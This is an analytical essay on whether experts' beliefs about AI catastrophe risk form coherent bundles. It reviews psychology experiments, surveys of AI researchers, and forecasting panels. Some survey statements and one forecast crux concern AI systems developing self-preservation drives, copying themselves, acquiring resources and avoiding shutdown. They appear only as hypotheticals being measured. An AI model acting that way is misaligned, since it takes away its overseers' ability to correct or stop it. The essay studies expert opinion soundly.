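Researchers asked participants whether they wanted a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether to raise or cut spending on education. Between a quarter and a third contradicted themselves, mostly by wanting both a smaller government and more spending on schools. The researchers pointed out the contradiction to a random half of these people, then asked all of them about five other kinds of spending, such as defence and foreign aid. Among those who wanted a smaller government, people who had been challenged supported less spending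 across the five categories than people who had not. On a scale from −1 (cut everything) to 1 (increase everything), the challenged group averaged 0.14, compared with 0.32 for the unchallenged group, in the first sample, and 0.08 compared with 0.23 in the second. The challenge had no clear effect on the few people who wanted a larger government.

People can therefore make their opinions consistent when someone points out a conflict. Party leaders, interest groups and commentators point out such conflicts to politicians every day, and Coppock and Green suggest that this is how elites come to hold consistent sets of opinions, though they did not follow any elites over time. If they are right, the consistency is real but has a social cause. A person who writes about AI on a forum where readers are quick to point out contradictions would be under similar pressure. That pressure could improve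 the writer's reasoning if the contradictions are real, or merely make the writer conform if readers object to any mixture of worried and relaxed views.

### Verdicts that reshape the evidence

Experiments on legal judgement found much more movement between beliefs. In Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, American students played the judge in an invented libel case. An investor, Smith, had posted a gloomy message about a software company called Quest, whose share price collapsed and which went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed about six points:

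1. whether the message was well founded
2. whether it caused the collapse
3. whether Smith acted out of spite
4. whether he broke a company rule
5. whether the law should regulate speech on the internet
6. whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not

Before they saw the case, the students rated each point on its own, in short scenarios that didn't mention Quest. After reaching a verdict, they rated the same points again as part of the case. The analysis covered 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour Quest, the average rating among students who decided for Quest moved from 0.37 to 1.42. Among those who decided for Smith, it moved from −0.20 to −1.56.

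The correlations among the six points changed even more, from an average of about 0.06 before the case to about 0.42 afterwards. At first, students who accepted the newspaper as a good analogy for the internet were slightly more likely to accept the telephone analogy too (a correlation of 0.28). By the end, those who accepted one tended to reject the other (−0.65). Three-quarters of the students were highly confident in their verdicts, although they had split almost evenly on the same evidence.

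In under an hour, people who had read the same material split into two confident camps with opposite bundles. Holyoak and Simon explain this with a process called constraint satisfaction, in which each argument supports a verdict and the verdict also supports each argument on its side. A student who leans slightly towards Quest finds Quest's other arguments a little more convincing, which strengthens the lean, and this continues until the student settles on one side. Of the students' early answers, only their view on whether the law should regulate the internet predicted their verdict, so that view may have tipped some students one way. In the Bayesian model of the second section, a change in belief about one claim also changes belief in a hypothesis and then in another claim, but only as far as new evidence warrants. Here the verdict adds no evidence, so letting it strengthen the arguments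 counts the same evidence twice.

Thirty of the students gave a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments before anyone asked them for a verdict. Most of the shift had already happened by then, so the students were not just defending a choice they had already made. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, found that ratings also shifted when students were not asked for a leaning first, and when they were asked only to memorise or understand the case. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read found similar shifts among people with different attitudes, and with both strong and weak evidence. When participants changed their preferred decision, their view of the facts changed to fit it.

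The effect may be smaller than it appears. Holyoak and Simon left out six students who changed sides between the preliminary leaning and the verdict, three of whom ended with ratings that didn't fit their verdict. The early ratings of truth, cause, motive and the company rule were about other people and companies, so students were later judging a new situation and not necessarily revising an old belief. The ratings of the two analogies are better evidence of revision, because the early and later questions were both about the internet, and these ratings shifted more than those for any other pair.

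People's memory of their earlier views seems to shift as well. In a small follow-up, 19 students tried to recall their original ratings a week after giving a verdict. Those who had found for Smith remembered starting at −1.32, but had actually started at −0.30. Those who had found for Quest remembered correctly. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but Holyoak and Simon reached the same conclusion from their experiments combined. An AI researcher who recalls expecting AI to have its own goals before worrying about catastrophe could likewise be misremembering the order.

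A further experiment changed one fact and measured what else changed, much as Coppock and Green did. Sixty-four students read the case. Half were told that Smith had a record of honest criticism of companies, and half that he had a record of harming them. As expected, this changed their view of his motive, by 4.6 points. It also changed their verdicts, as 78 per cent sided with Quest when Smith had the bad record and 28 per cent when he had the good one. Their views on the other issues in the case shifted too, by an average of 1.6 points, more than a third of the change in motive.

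Most of this carry-over needs no special explanation, because a man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have posted an unfounded message and to have broken a rule. The two groups did not differ reliably on the regulation of speech or the choice of analogy, the points that have no logical connection to Smith's character. Holyoak and Simon did find one less direct effect, in a second case about staff bonuses at another company. Students who had read that Smith had a bad character were more inclined to accept an argument about who had earned the profits when it came from the side that likened the company to a newspaper. That result only just reached significance, and the students' verdicts in the second case did not differ reliably.

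### Why beliefs moved in the courtroom and not in politics

The carry-over was more than a third in the Smith case and close to zero in the opinion-article study. Part of the difference comes from real inferences, since Smith's character is evidence about several of the points in dispute. But the format also differed, because the students met all six points at once, as two opposing sets of arguments about a single case. Readers of an article about Amtrak saw no explanation of how train subsidies and veterans' health care belong to one dispute, though the researchers thought the connection obvious. Ratings in the Smith case shifted even among students who were only memorising it, so carry-over does not seem to require making a decision, and presenting the arguments as two sides of a single question may be enough.

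If so, p(doom) could work for AI beliefs as the verdict did for the students. It is a single question on which many ambiguous points bear, such as how AI systems will acquire goals and how well people will coordinate. Someone who reads a technical paper about shutdown mechanisms might change their mind only about those mechanisms. If the same person read an account of the AI debate as a contest between doomers and boomers and began to lean one way, several of their other beliefs might shift without new evidence. Researchers could test this conjecture by giving two groups the same arguments about AI, presented to one group as separate topics and to the other as the case for and against catastrophe, and comparing how strongly each group's answers correlate afterwards. The test would need no group cue, so any bundle it produced would come from within each mind.

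### From volunteers to AI researchers

How far these findings apply to AI researchers depends on the question. Macy and colleagues chose statements on which people had no settled views, and they accept that strong religious, cultural and ideological commitments shape opinions on older controversies. A researcher who has argued for fifteen years that AI will pursue its own goals is unlikely to abandon that view because a rival camp has adopted it. But new questions constantly come up in the AI debate, such as whether a particular law is wise or a new method of testing models can be trusted. On these, experts are more like the participants, and the first well-known people in a camp to take a side may determine which side the rest take. The old beliefs could also have formed this way when the questions were new and few people were discussing them, although an experiment on volunteers cannot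 show that they did.

Expertise should help people see which beliefs bear on one another, which favours linkage, but it also gives them more material for defending a conclusion. The coherence experiments did not test experts, since the participants were mostly students given an invented case. The results suggest that ambiguity is an important condition, and the evidence about future AI systems is more ambiguous than the evidence about Smith.

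The elite sample is the closest to experts in any of these studies, though its members were well informed about politics in general and were not specialists in rail funding or bank regulation. The articles shifted their views about half as much as those of the MTurk sample. Field's short readings barely shifted AI researchers' views. Such small effects make it hard to test whether changing one belief changes another. Suppose a reading shifted experts' answers to one question about AI by 0.22 standard deviations, as in the elite sample, and a fifth of that carried over to a second question. The second shift would be 0.044 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 8,100 people in each group. Asking everyone the same questions before and after the reading would reduce that number, but probably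 still to thousands, whereas Field recruited 111.

A few experts whose views change a lot would be more informative than thousands whose views hardly change. An adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides investigate their disagreement together, at least gives participants time to change their minds. For this test, the organisers would need to record all the participants' beliefs at the start, including those with little bearing on the question under discussion, and ask about them again whenever someone changed position.

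## Surveys of which AI beliefs experts hold together

Most surveys of AI researchers ask for forecasts, such as when AGI will arrive or how likely extinction is. Field asked each respondent to rate nine statements to find out which beliefs underlie a high or low estimate of the risk. The statements came from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk. Field used a language model to identify the experts' main objections and turned the nine most common into statements.

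Field found the 111 respondents by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The table gives their average rating of each statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements are slightly shortened.

| Statement | All | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
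| Some AIs may be moral patients | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
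| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

### What the two clusters consist of

Field drew a network linking any two answers with a statistically significant correlation of 0.25 or more. Its "tool" cluster contains the beliefs that AIs will be tools, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated, along with a wish for AGI soon. Its "agent" cluster links the belief that self-preservation drives will emerge with the belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

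A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in the other. With 86 respondents, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Field chose the five statements in the network because they had the strongest correlations of the nine, and the strongest of many estimates tend to be too high.

Some of the correlations are also unsurprising. Someone who expects AIs to have no goals or drives can hardly expect them to develop drives for self-preservation. But at least 20 per cent of respondents must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, since 43 per cent agreed with the first statement and 77 per cent with the second. These respondents did not treat the two statements as opposites.

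The industry professionals also gave mixed answers. They agreed more than the other two groups that catastrophic risks are overstated, but they most firmly rejected the claim that safety work wastes time. Even among the safety researchers, the most worried group, most wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", and few wanted to rule it out for ever.

Correlations between statements also don't show that people fall into two groups. The same statements would correlate if respondents' concern varied along a single scale, with most people near the middle. To find groups, a researcher has to sort respondents by their whole pattern of answers.

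### What the safety researchers contribute

The safety researchers differ most from everyone else, but there are very few of them. Field reports that 66.3 per cent of respondents were academics, 16.3 per cent industry professionals, 9.3 per cent safety researchers and 8.1 per cent others. These shares exactly match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, so probably only 86 of the 111 respondents answered the question about their work. Each of the safety researchers' nine averages is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. If one of the seven had changed an answer by one point, the average for that question would have moved by 0.14.

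The professions' averages can still help with the third of the four tests, whether a correlation persists inside each group. Field published correlations only for the whole sample, but we can calculate how strongly two answers would correlate if they were unrelated inside every profession and only the professions' averages differed.

The other averages fit 55 academics and 14 industry professionals. Weighted by these group sizes, the group averages for the statements that risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off have a covariance of 0.226. Dividing this by the two standard deviations for the whole sample, 1.19 and 1.32, gives a correlation of 0.14, nearly all of it due to the seven safety researchers. The same calculation gives 0.08 for the statements about tools and overstated risks, and 0.05 for those about tools and turning AIs off.

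These figures are well below the 0.25 that a pair needed to enter Field's network. Any of these pairs that reached 0.25 must therefore also correlate among people in the same profession, which favours linkage. But profession is a rough proxy for social group. The academics work in many departments and countries and follow different people online, so smaller circles among them could still each have their own bundle.

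The question about moral patients, which barely correlated with the rest, gives a similar result. The gap between professions would, on its own, produce a correlation of about −0.11 with the belief that risks are overstated, so within a profession, views on AI welfare probably have little to do with views on danger. Support for moral patienthood was similar only between the academics and the industry professionals, although Field describes it as similar across groups. The safety researchers' extra point of agreement could come from their colleagues' influence or from the kind of person who chooses that work.

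The size of the gaps is harder to explain by linkage. If safety researchers were more worried mainly because they expect AI to have its own goals, they should differ from academics at least as much about goals as about the conclusions they draw from them. But they differ by only 0.52 points on whether AIs will be tools and 0.36 on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, compared with 1.64 on turning AIs off and 1.70 on whether the risks are overstated.

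Another argument could explain this, for example that a sufficiently capable system would outwit its operators whatever its goals. The wording may also matter, since Field's full statement is that drives will "spontaneously emerge", and a safety researcher might expect them to come from training instead. With seven people, each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the true gap on goals could be much larger. But the pattern also fits a group that has adopted a conclusion more firmly than the premises for it.

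Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship, the ERA:AI programme in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work. They had probably come across many of the same arguments and people, so the survey cannot show whether any agreement among them came from the arguments or from social influence.

### Knowing the vocabulary

Field attributes the scepticism to unfamiliarity with AI safety. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from the field, including "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans). Field describes the results inconsistently, writing in one place that 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence and in another that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. According to the paper's table, 63 per cent of all respondents and 70 per cent of academics had never heard of the term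 or had only heard of it. For scalable oversight, the figures were 58 and 63 per cent.

People who knew the terms were more worried. Of those who knew the term scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Part of this difference may come from the seven safety researchers, whose average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If 20 of the 86 respondents knew the term, three of them agreed. If those 20 included all seven safety researchers, three of the other 13 agreed, or 23 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 18.

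Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, rather than from rejecting its premises. If so, arguments produce the worried beliefs, and people who have met the arguments hold more of them. But people usually learn specialised vocabulary from supervisors, reading groups and forums where most other members are already worried, rather than from arguments alone. Those who were worried to begin with also have more reason to learn it. Researchers could separate the influence of arguments from social influence by asking respondents where they first met a term and who recommended the reading.

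Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. It accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance, so most of the disagreement must come from something else.

### What the readings changed

Field's reading experiment could have tested the claim about unfamiliarity directly, because people read an argument without the community around it. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four texts. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that people will fail to align AI. An essay by Bill Joy warned about technology in general and discussed other technologies more than AI. An extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, did not mention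 AGI or extinction and served as the baseline.

After reading, respondents agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. These shifts were similar across texts. Readers rated Russell's extract the most convincing.

The experiment was too small to show "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews", though Field takes the lack of movement as support for them. Only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per text. If answers before and after reading correlated at 0.8, a comparison of two texts would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least half a standard deviation. None of the opinion articles in Coppock and Green's study had an effect that large, even on its own topic. So the readings may have persuaded people as much as an ordinary newspaper article does without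 the survey detecting it.

### Larger samples, looser bundles

Researchers have put several beliefs to much larger samples of AI researchers, though these surveys were not designed to measure bundles. The one that Heninger spot-checked in 2022 belongs to a series from the research group AI Impacts, whose surveys asked machine learning researchers about human-level AI (HLAI), among other things. He looked at three pairs of answers:

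- the chance that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after HLAI, and the year by which HLAI was as likely as not
- the chance of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of HLAI, and the chance of HLAI within 20 years
- the chance of extinction because humans lose control of HLAI, and the chance of HLAI within ten years

None of the pairs looked correlated to him. He was not sure whether the respondents had several detailed models of the future or lacked even a simple one.

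The choice of pairs could also explain the result. All three involve timelines, and the first two compare timelines with takeoff speed. Christiano and Kokotajlo had described one mechanism that makes that correlation positive and another that makes it negative. If some people in a sample rely on one mechanism and some on the other, the sample could show no correlation even if everyone had reasoned carefully. Heninger also judged the plots by eye, and a correlation as weak as 0.25 is easy to miss that way. His check is therefore evidence against a strong general pessimism among machine learning researchers, but it does not rule out bundles as loose as Field's. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey, in 2023 and 2024 according to the *FAQ* on its methods, so anyone with the answers could do the check properly on newer data.

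The largest recent sample is in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London. In June and July 2024, 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers answered the survey, a response rate of 7.6 per cent. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51 per cent agreed and 24 per cent disagreed.

Respondents also described in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Hype was a more common answer among those who did not think AGI inevitable, at 10 per cent compared with 2 per cent.

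If we count only the 24 per cent who disagreed as non-believers, we can convert these percentages into correlations. Believing that AGI is inevitable then correlates at about 0.10 with naming existential risk or alignment and at about −0.18 with naming hype. The first correlation is small, but it could hardly have been larger because so few people named existential risk. Leaving aside people with no view on AGI, about nine in ten of those who named it thought AGI inevitable. Entailment produces this pattern, in which one combination of beliefs is almost missing. People who do not expect AGI rarely fear extinction above all else, while most people who expect it worry more about something else.

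Believers in AGI were also much more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. In the worried bundle, expecting powerful AI goes with wanting to slow down, but here it went with wanting faster development. The half of researchers who expect AGI may include a small minority who fear it and a larger group who look forward to it, so the result does not mean that the same individuals feared extinction and wanted speed. Both groups expect AGI, so some further belief or value must divide them.

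Linkage less easily explains why privacy was the main worry of 5 per cent of believers in AGI and 2 per cent of the others, because the arrival of AGI has no obvious bearing on privacy. The correlation is only about 0.07. Since each respondent could give only one main worry, anyone who named hype was unlikely to name privacy as well. The non-believers' focus on hype could therefore account for much of the difference.

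O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, in which Luye Bao and two co-authors asked 2,352 AI scientists about the risks and benefits of AI. Bao's team then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method, to group scientists who answered alike. The largest group, 40.9 per cent, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8 per cent were ambiguous, 20.6 per cent were positive and 9.5 per cent were sceptical. Bao's questions concerned AI's effects on society in general, which may be why the groups look so different from Field's two clusters. But the result is hard to reconcile with a research field split into a worried camp and a dismissive one.

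### Disagreement inside the safety community

If social alignment produces the worried bundle, opinions should be most uniform among people who work on AI risk full-time and know one another. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people at or recently departed from organisations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. The 44 who answered estimated the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and the probability that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

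The median answers were 20 and 30 per cent, but individual answers to the first question ran from about 2 to 98 per cent. Bensinger had expected more agreement. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give a claim close to the first question a probability above 10 per cent. In the survey, 58 per cent (11 of 19) of the technical and strategy researchers from those organisations did so. People may therefore think their community's beliefs are more uniform than they are, which is a reason for caution about Heninger's impression that answers on AI risk go together.

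Employers did seem to matter somewhat. Five respondents from FHI gave answers at or very near 10 per cent on the first question and between 10 and 15 per cent on the second, well below the medians for the whole sample. At least one other FHI researcher gave higher figures, 20 and 40 per cent. Colleagues at FHI may have converged on a number, or FHI may have hired people who already agreed. Only 27 of the 44 respondents named an employer, so the pattern is based on few people.

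Some respondents to Bensinger's survey gave different answers to its two questions, even though the answers might be expected to match. One gave 20 per cent and 90 per cent, explaining that technical research was necessary but that avoiding disaster would take a much broader effort. The questions are too similar for the correlation between their answers to show that beliefs come in bundles, but the comments show respondents working out how one belief bears on the other.

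### Panels that return to the same experts

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts. Computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, with small and rarely significant differences between the groups. If people mainly took their forecasts from professional colleagues, the groups should have differed more. This is limited evidence against social influence, though, because economists and computer scientists may read the same news about AI, and the divisions that matter for AI risk cut across professions.

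Across the panel's questions, 49 per cent of the total variation in forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51 per cent from disagreement between experts. Many experts who disagree with each other therefore still think the other's figure is possible. They don't seem to form two camps with no doubts, although most of the questions were about AI's capabilities and adoption rather than catastrophe.

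A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show whether one belief moves when another does. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect such data. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one level of their first answer. The Institute would need to repeat several questions to check whether the people who changed their view of AI's impact also changed their views on timelines and risk.

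Conditional questions show more directly how a person connects two beliefs. In a round held in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked panelists to estimate many of the risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. A panelist who gives a catastrophe the same probability under slow and rapid progress does not connect beliefs about AI progress and catastrophe, however strongly those beliefs correlate across the panel. A panelist who gives it a much higher probability under rapid progress does connect them, although the connection may have come from other people.

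Conditional questions can also help locate the source of a disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) splits experts' disagreement about those effects into two parts, one from how fast they expect AI to progress and a larger one from what they expect highly capable AI to do to the economy. Agreeing about the pace of AI would therefore leave most of their disagreement in place. If disagreement about p(doom) follows the same pattern, learning that AGI will arrive early would not bring the camps much closer together, because they would still disagree about what AGI will do.

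Some panels also try to remove the influence of personal ties. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel in late 2025 that used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, experts rated each risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning and revised their answers. Anonymity removes most of the pressure to agree with a particular person but still lets experts see each other's arguments. The fourth test could use this design but show only half the experts who wrote each argument. If positions moved towards friends and allies only when the names were visible, personal ties would be causing some of the shift.

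Comparisons between countries would help with the first test. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers from 92 countries, with 25 per cent in the United States, 11 per cent in the United Kingdom and 8 per cent in China. They found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue, but they were comparing how many people held each view. Two countries could match on every question taken singly and still differ in which views go together. The survey was also in English and went to people who publish in English, so its respondents in China and the United States may read the same papers and posts. A better test would compare researchers who publish mainly in Chinese with those who publish mainly in English, and ask whether believing that AGI is inevitable goes with wanting faster development in both groups.

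Carlsmith's six conditional premises would suit such a survey, because someone who doubts that power-seeking AI will ever be built can still say how likely it would be to disempower humanity if it were. Researchers could put the premises to both camps, record each respondent's employer and co-authors, and see whether people who give a low probability to the first premise also give low ones to the rest. The premise about incentives to build such systems and the premise about how hard they are to align depend on quite different evidence, so a strong correlation between those two answers would be difficult to explain by reasoning from a shared hypothesis about AI.

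## The reasons experts give when they disagree about AI risk

Before it set up its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to look for the sources of their disagreement. In this adversarial collaboration, held in April and May 2023, participants had to summarise their opponents' views and look for evidence that would change each side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The journal Risk Analysis later published a version as Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

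### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended participants for this group. The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly but argued constructively, so the results cover only the two ends of the debate.

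All the participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The participants debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls every two weeks. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this century may be decisive, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

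| p(doom) | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but the debate itself seems to have caused little of the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of them said that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and one of these three lowered their estimate from 60 per cent to 30. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The organisers had also picked people with extreme estimates, so some drift towards the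 middle was likely anyway.

### What a conditional forecast measures

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. They chose 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes and four for longer forecasts of about an hour. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant's p(doom) would have to be if the event did not happen.

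Like the conditional questions on the Institute's later panel, these answers directly measure how beliefs are linked within each mind. The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

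Rosenberg and colleagues give the forecasts of two participants under the invented names Yael and Blake:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that evaluators find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| p(doom) if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| p(doom) if they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% |
| p(doom) now | 22.9% | 0.20% |

Yael's third figure can be calculated from the others. Today's p(doom) must equal the average of the two conditional figures, weighted by the probability of each outcome, so p(doom) without the finding is (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685 = 19.4 per cent.

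In Yael's probabilities, the finding and the catastrophe are weakly linked. Their covariance is 0.315 × (0.305 − 0.229) = 0.024, and dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.465 and 0.420, gives a correlation of 0.12. In Blake's probabilities the correlation is about 0.002. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate that learning the answer would remove 1.35 per cent of the median concerned participant's uncertainty about catastrophe. Even if all participants could learn the answer to the question most informative to them, the median reduction would be 5.3 per cent among the concerned and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics.

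Yael and Blake are now 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap grows to 30.3 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. Otherwise it shrinks to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance that evaluators find the abilities at 22.2 per cent, a compromise between Yael's and Blake's forecasts, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. One of the best cruxes in the study would therefore narrow the gap by about one point on average. On the logarithmic scale the researchers use, it removes 5.35 per cent of the disagreement.

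Even that point depends on whose forecast we use. With Yael's 31.5 per cent, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because coherent forecasters cannot expect their own p(doom) to fall. With Blake's 15 per cent, it is 20.9. The question narrows the expected gap only because they disagree about how the evaluations will turn out.

The disagreement about the crux accounts for only a small part of the disagreement about catastrophe. If Yael adopted Blake's 15 per cent probability for the crux and kept both conditional estimates, Yael's p(doom) would be 0.15 × 30.5 + 0.85 × 19.4 = 21.1 per cent. That would remove 1.8 points of the 22.7-point gap, or 8 per cent. The rest would remain because Yael and Blake would draw different conclusions from the same result.

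The crux matters more to some pairs. Riley, who is concerned, gives the finding a 55 per cent chance and would put p(doom) at 35 per cent if it happened and 23.9 per cent if it did not. Flint, a sceptic, gives the finding a 1 per cent chance. If Riley adopted Flint's forecast, Riley's p(doom) would fall from 30 to 24 per cent, closing about a fifth of the gap between them. This was the best crux for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

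These figures may understate the linkage. A forecaster with a p(doom) of 0.1 per cent cannot coherently give more than a 10 per cent chance to news that would raise it to 1 per cent, so sceptics' expected changes must be small. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about each event separately, and several surprises together might move people much more than one. Participants may also have imagined different events. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that a model might avoid shutdown by renting computers from several companies, or might have to break into secure computing clusters, which is far harder. Worried participants may have pictured the second case and sceptics the first.

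### Beliefs that separate the camps without moving them

Some beliefs divided the camps sharply even though they had little or no bearing on p(doom) for the people who held them. The median concerned participant gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2 per cent. Every concerned participant gave a higher figure than every sceptic.

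But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight less worried, and four would not change their estimate. Among the concerned, five would become more worried and six less. Expecting explosive growth went together with expecting catastrophe in the concerned camp, but those six would lower their p(doom) if they learned that the growth had happened.

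There is a reasonable explanation for this. One concerned participant reasoned that a year of such growth would mean that superintelligence almost certainly existed and had not yet killed everyone. Someone who already expects superintelligence would learn little about its arrival from the growth, but would learn that people had survived it so far. So the belief that AI will be extremely powerful could lead one person to make both forecasts, and seeing the growth could still lower that person's estimate of the risk. A survey that found a positive correlation between the two forecasts across people would mislead readers about how these six would change their minds.

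The answers to six other questions would not have changed the p(doom) of the median participant in either camp, but the camps still made different forecasts on five of them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| US government requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing instrumental subgoals | 65% | 14% |
| At least 40% of a panel of scientists agree that most intelligent agents would pursue such goals | 50% | 30% |
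| US growth averages 4% a year or more from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% |
| One US party's voters are at least twice as likely to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |

The gap on testing is the most interesting, because the median participant in each camp thought the answer irrelevant to catastrophe. Social alignment predicts that bundles will include beliefs that do not bear on each other. But people who expect rapid progress may expect more of everything, including regulation. They could also think that compulsory testing reduces the danger while its adoption is a sign that the danger has grown, and these effects may cancel out. Participants made their forecasts quickly, and many gave only brief reasons.

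The sceptics about catastrophe expected slower progress than the concerned on most questions about AI's abilities, but faster progress on two. They gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, compared with 10 per cent among the concerned, and a 70 per cent chance of reaching a milestone in coding, compared with 65 per cent.

### Whose change of mind would count

Of the cruxes that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say that their p(doom) had halved. The group's median p(doom) would be 6 per cent if they did and 32 per cent if they did not. The sceptics' crux was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would put the risk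 of extinction at 5 per cent or more. The sceptics' median p(doom) would be 1 per cent if so and 0.02 per cent if not.

Neither camp gave the other's authorities as much weight as its own. Of the nine sceptics who considered the alignment researchers' views, seven would not change their estimates and the other two would only lower theirs. One sceptic, whom the study calls Gus, explained that "they seem to think very differently to me". The concerned would respond somewhat to superforecasters, but much less than to alignment researchers. Learning what the alignment researchers thought would therefore tend to push the camps apart. The expected gap between Riley and a sceptic called Claire, whose p(doom) would stay at 0.0000001 per cent, grows by about three points.

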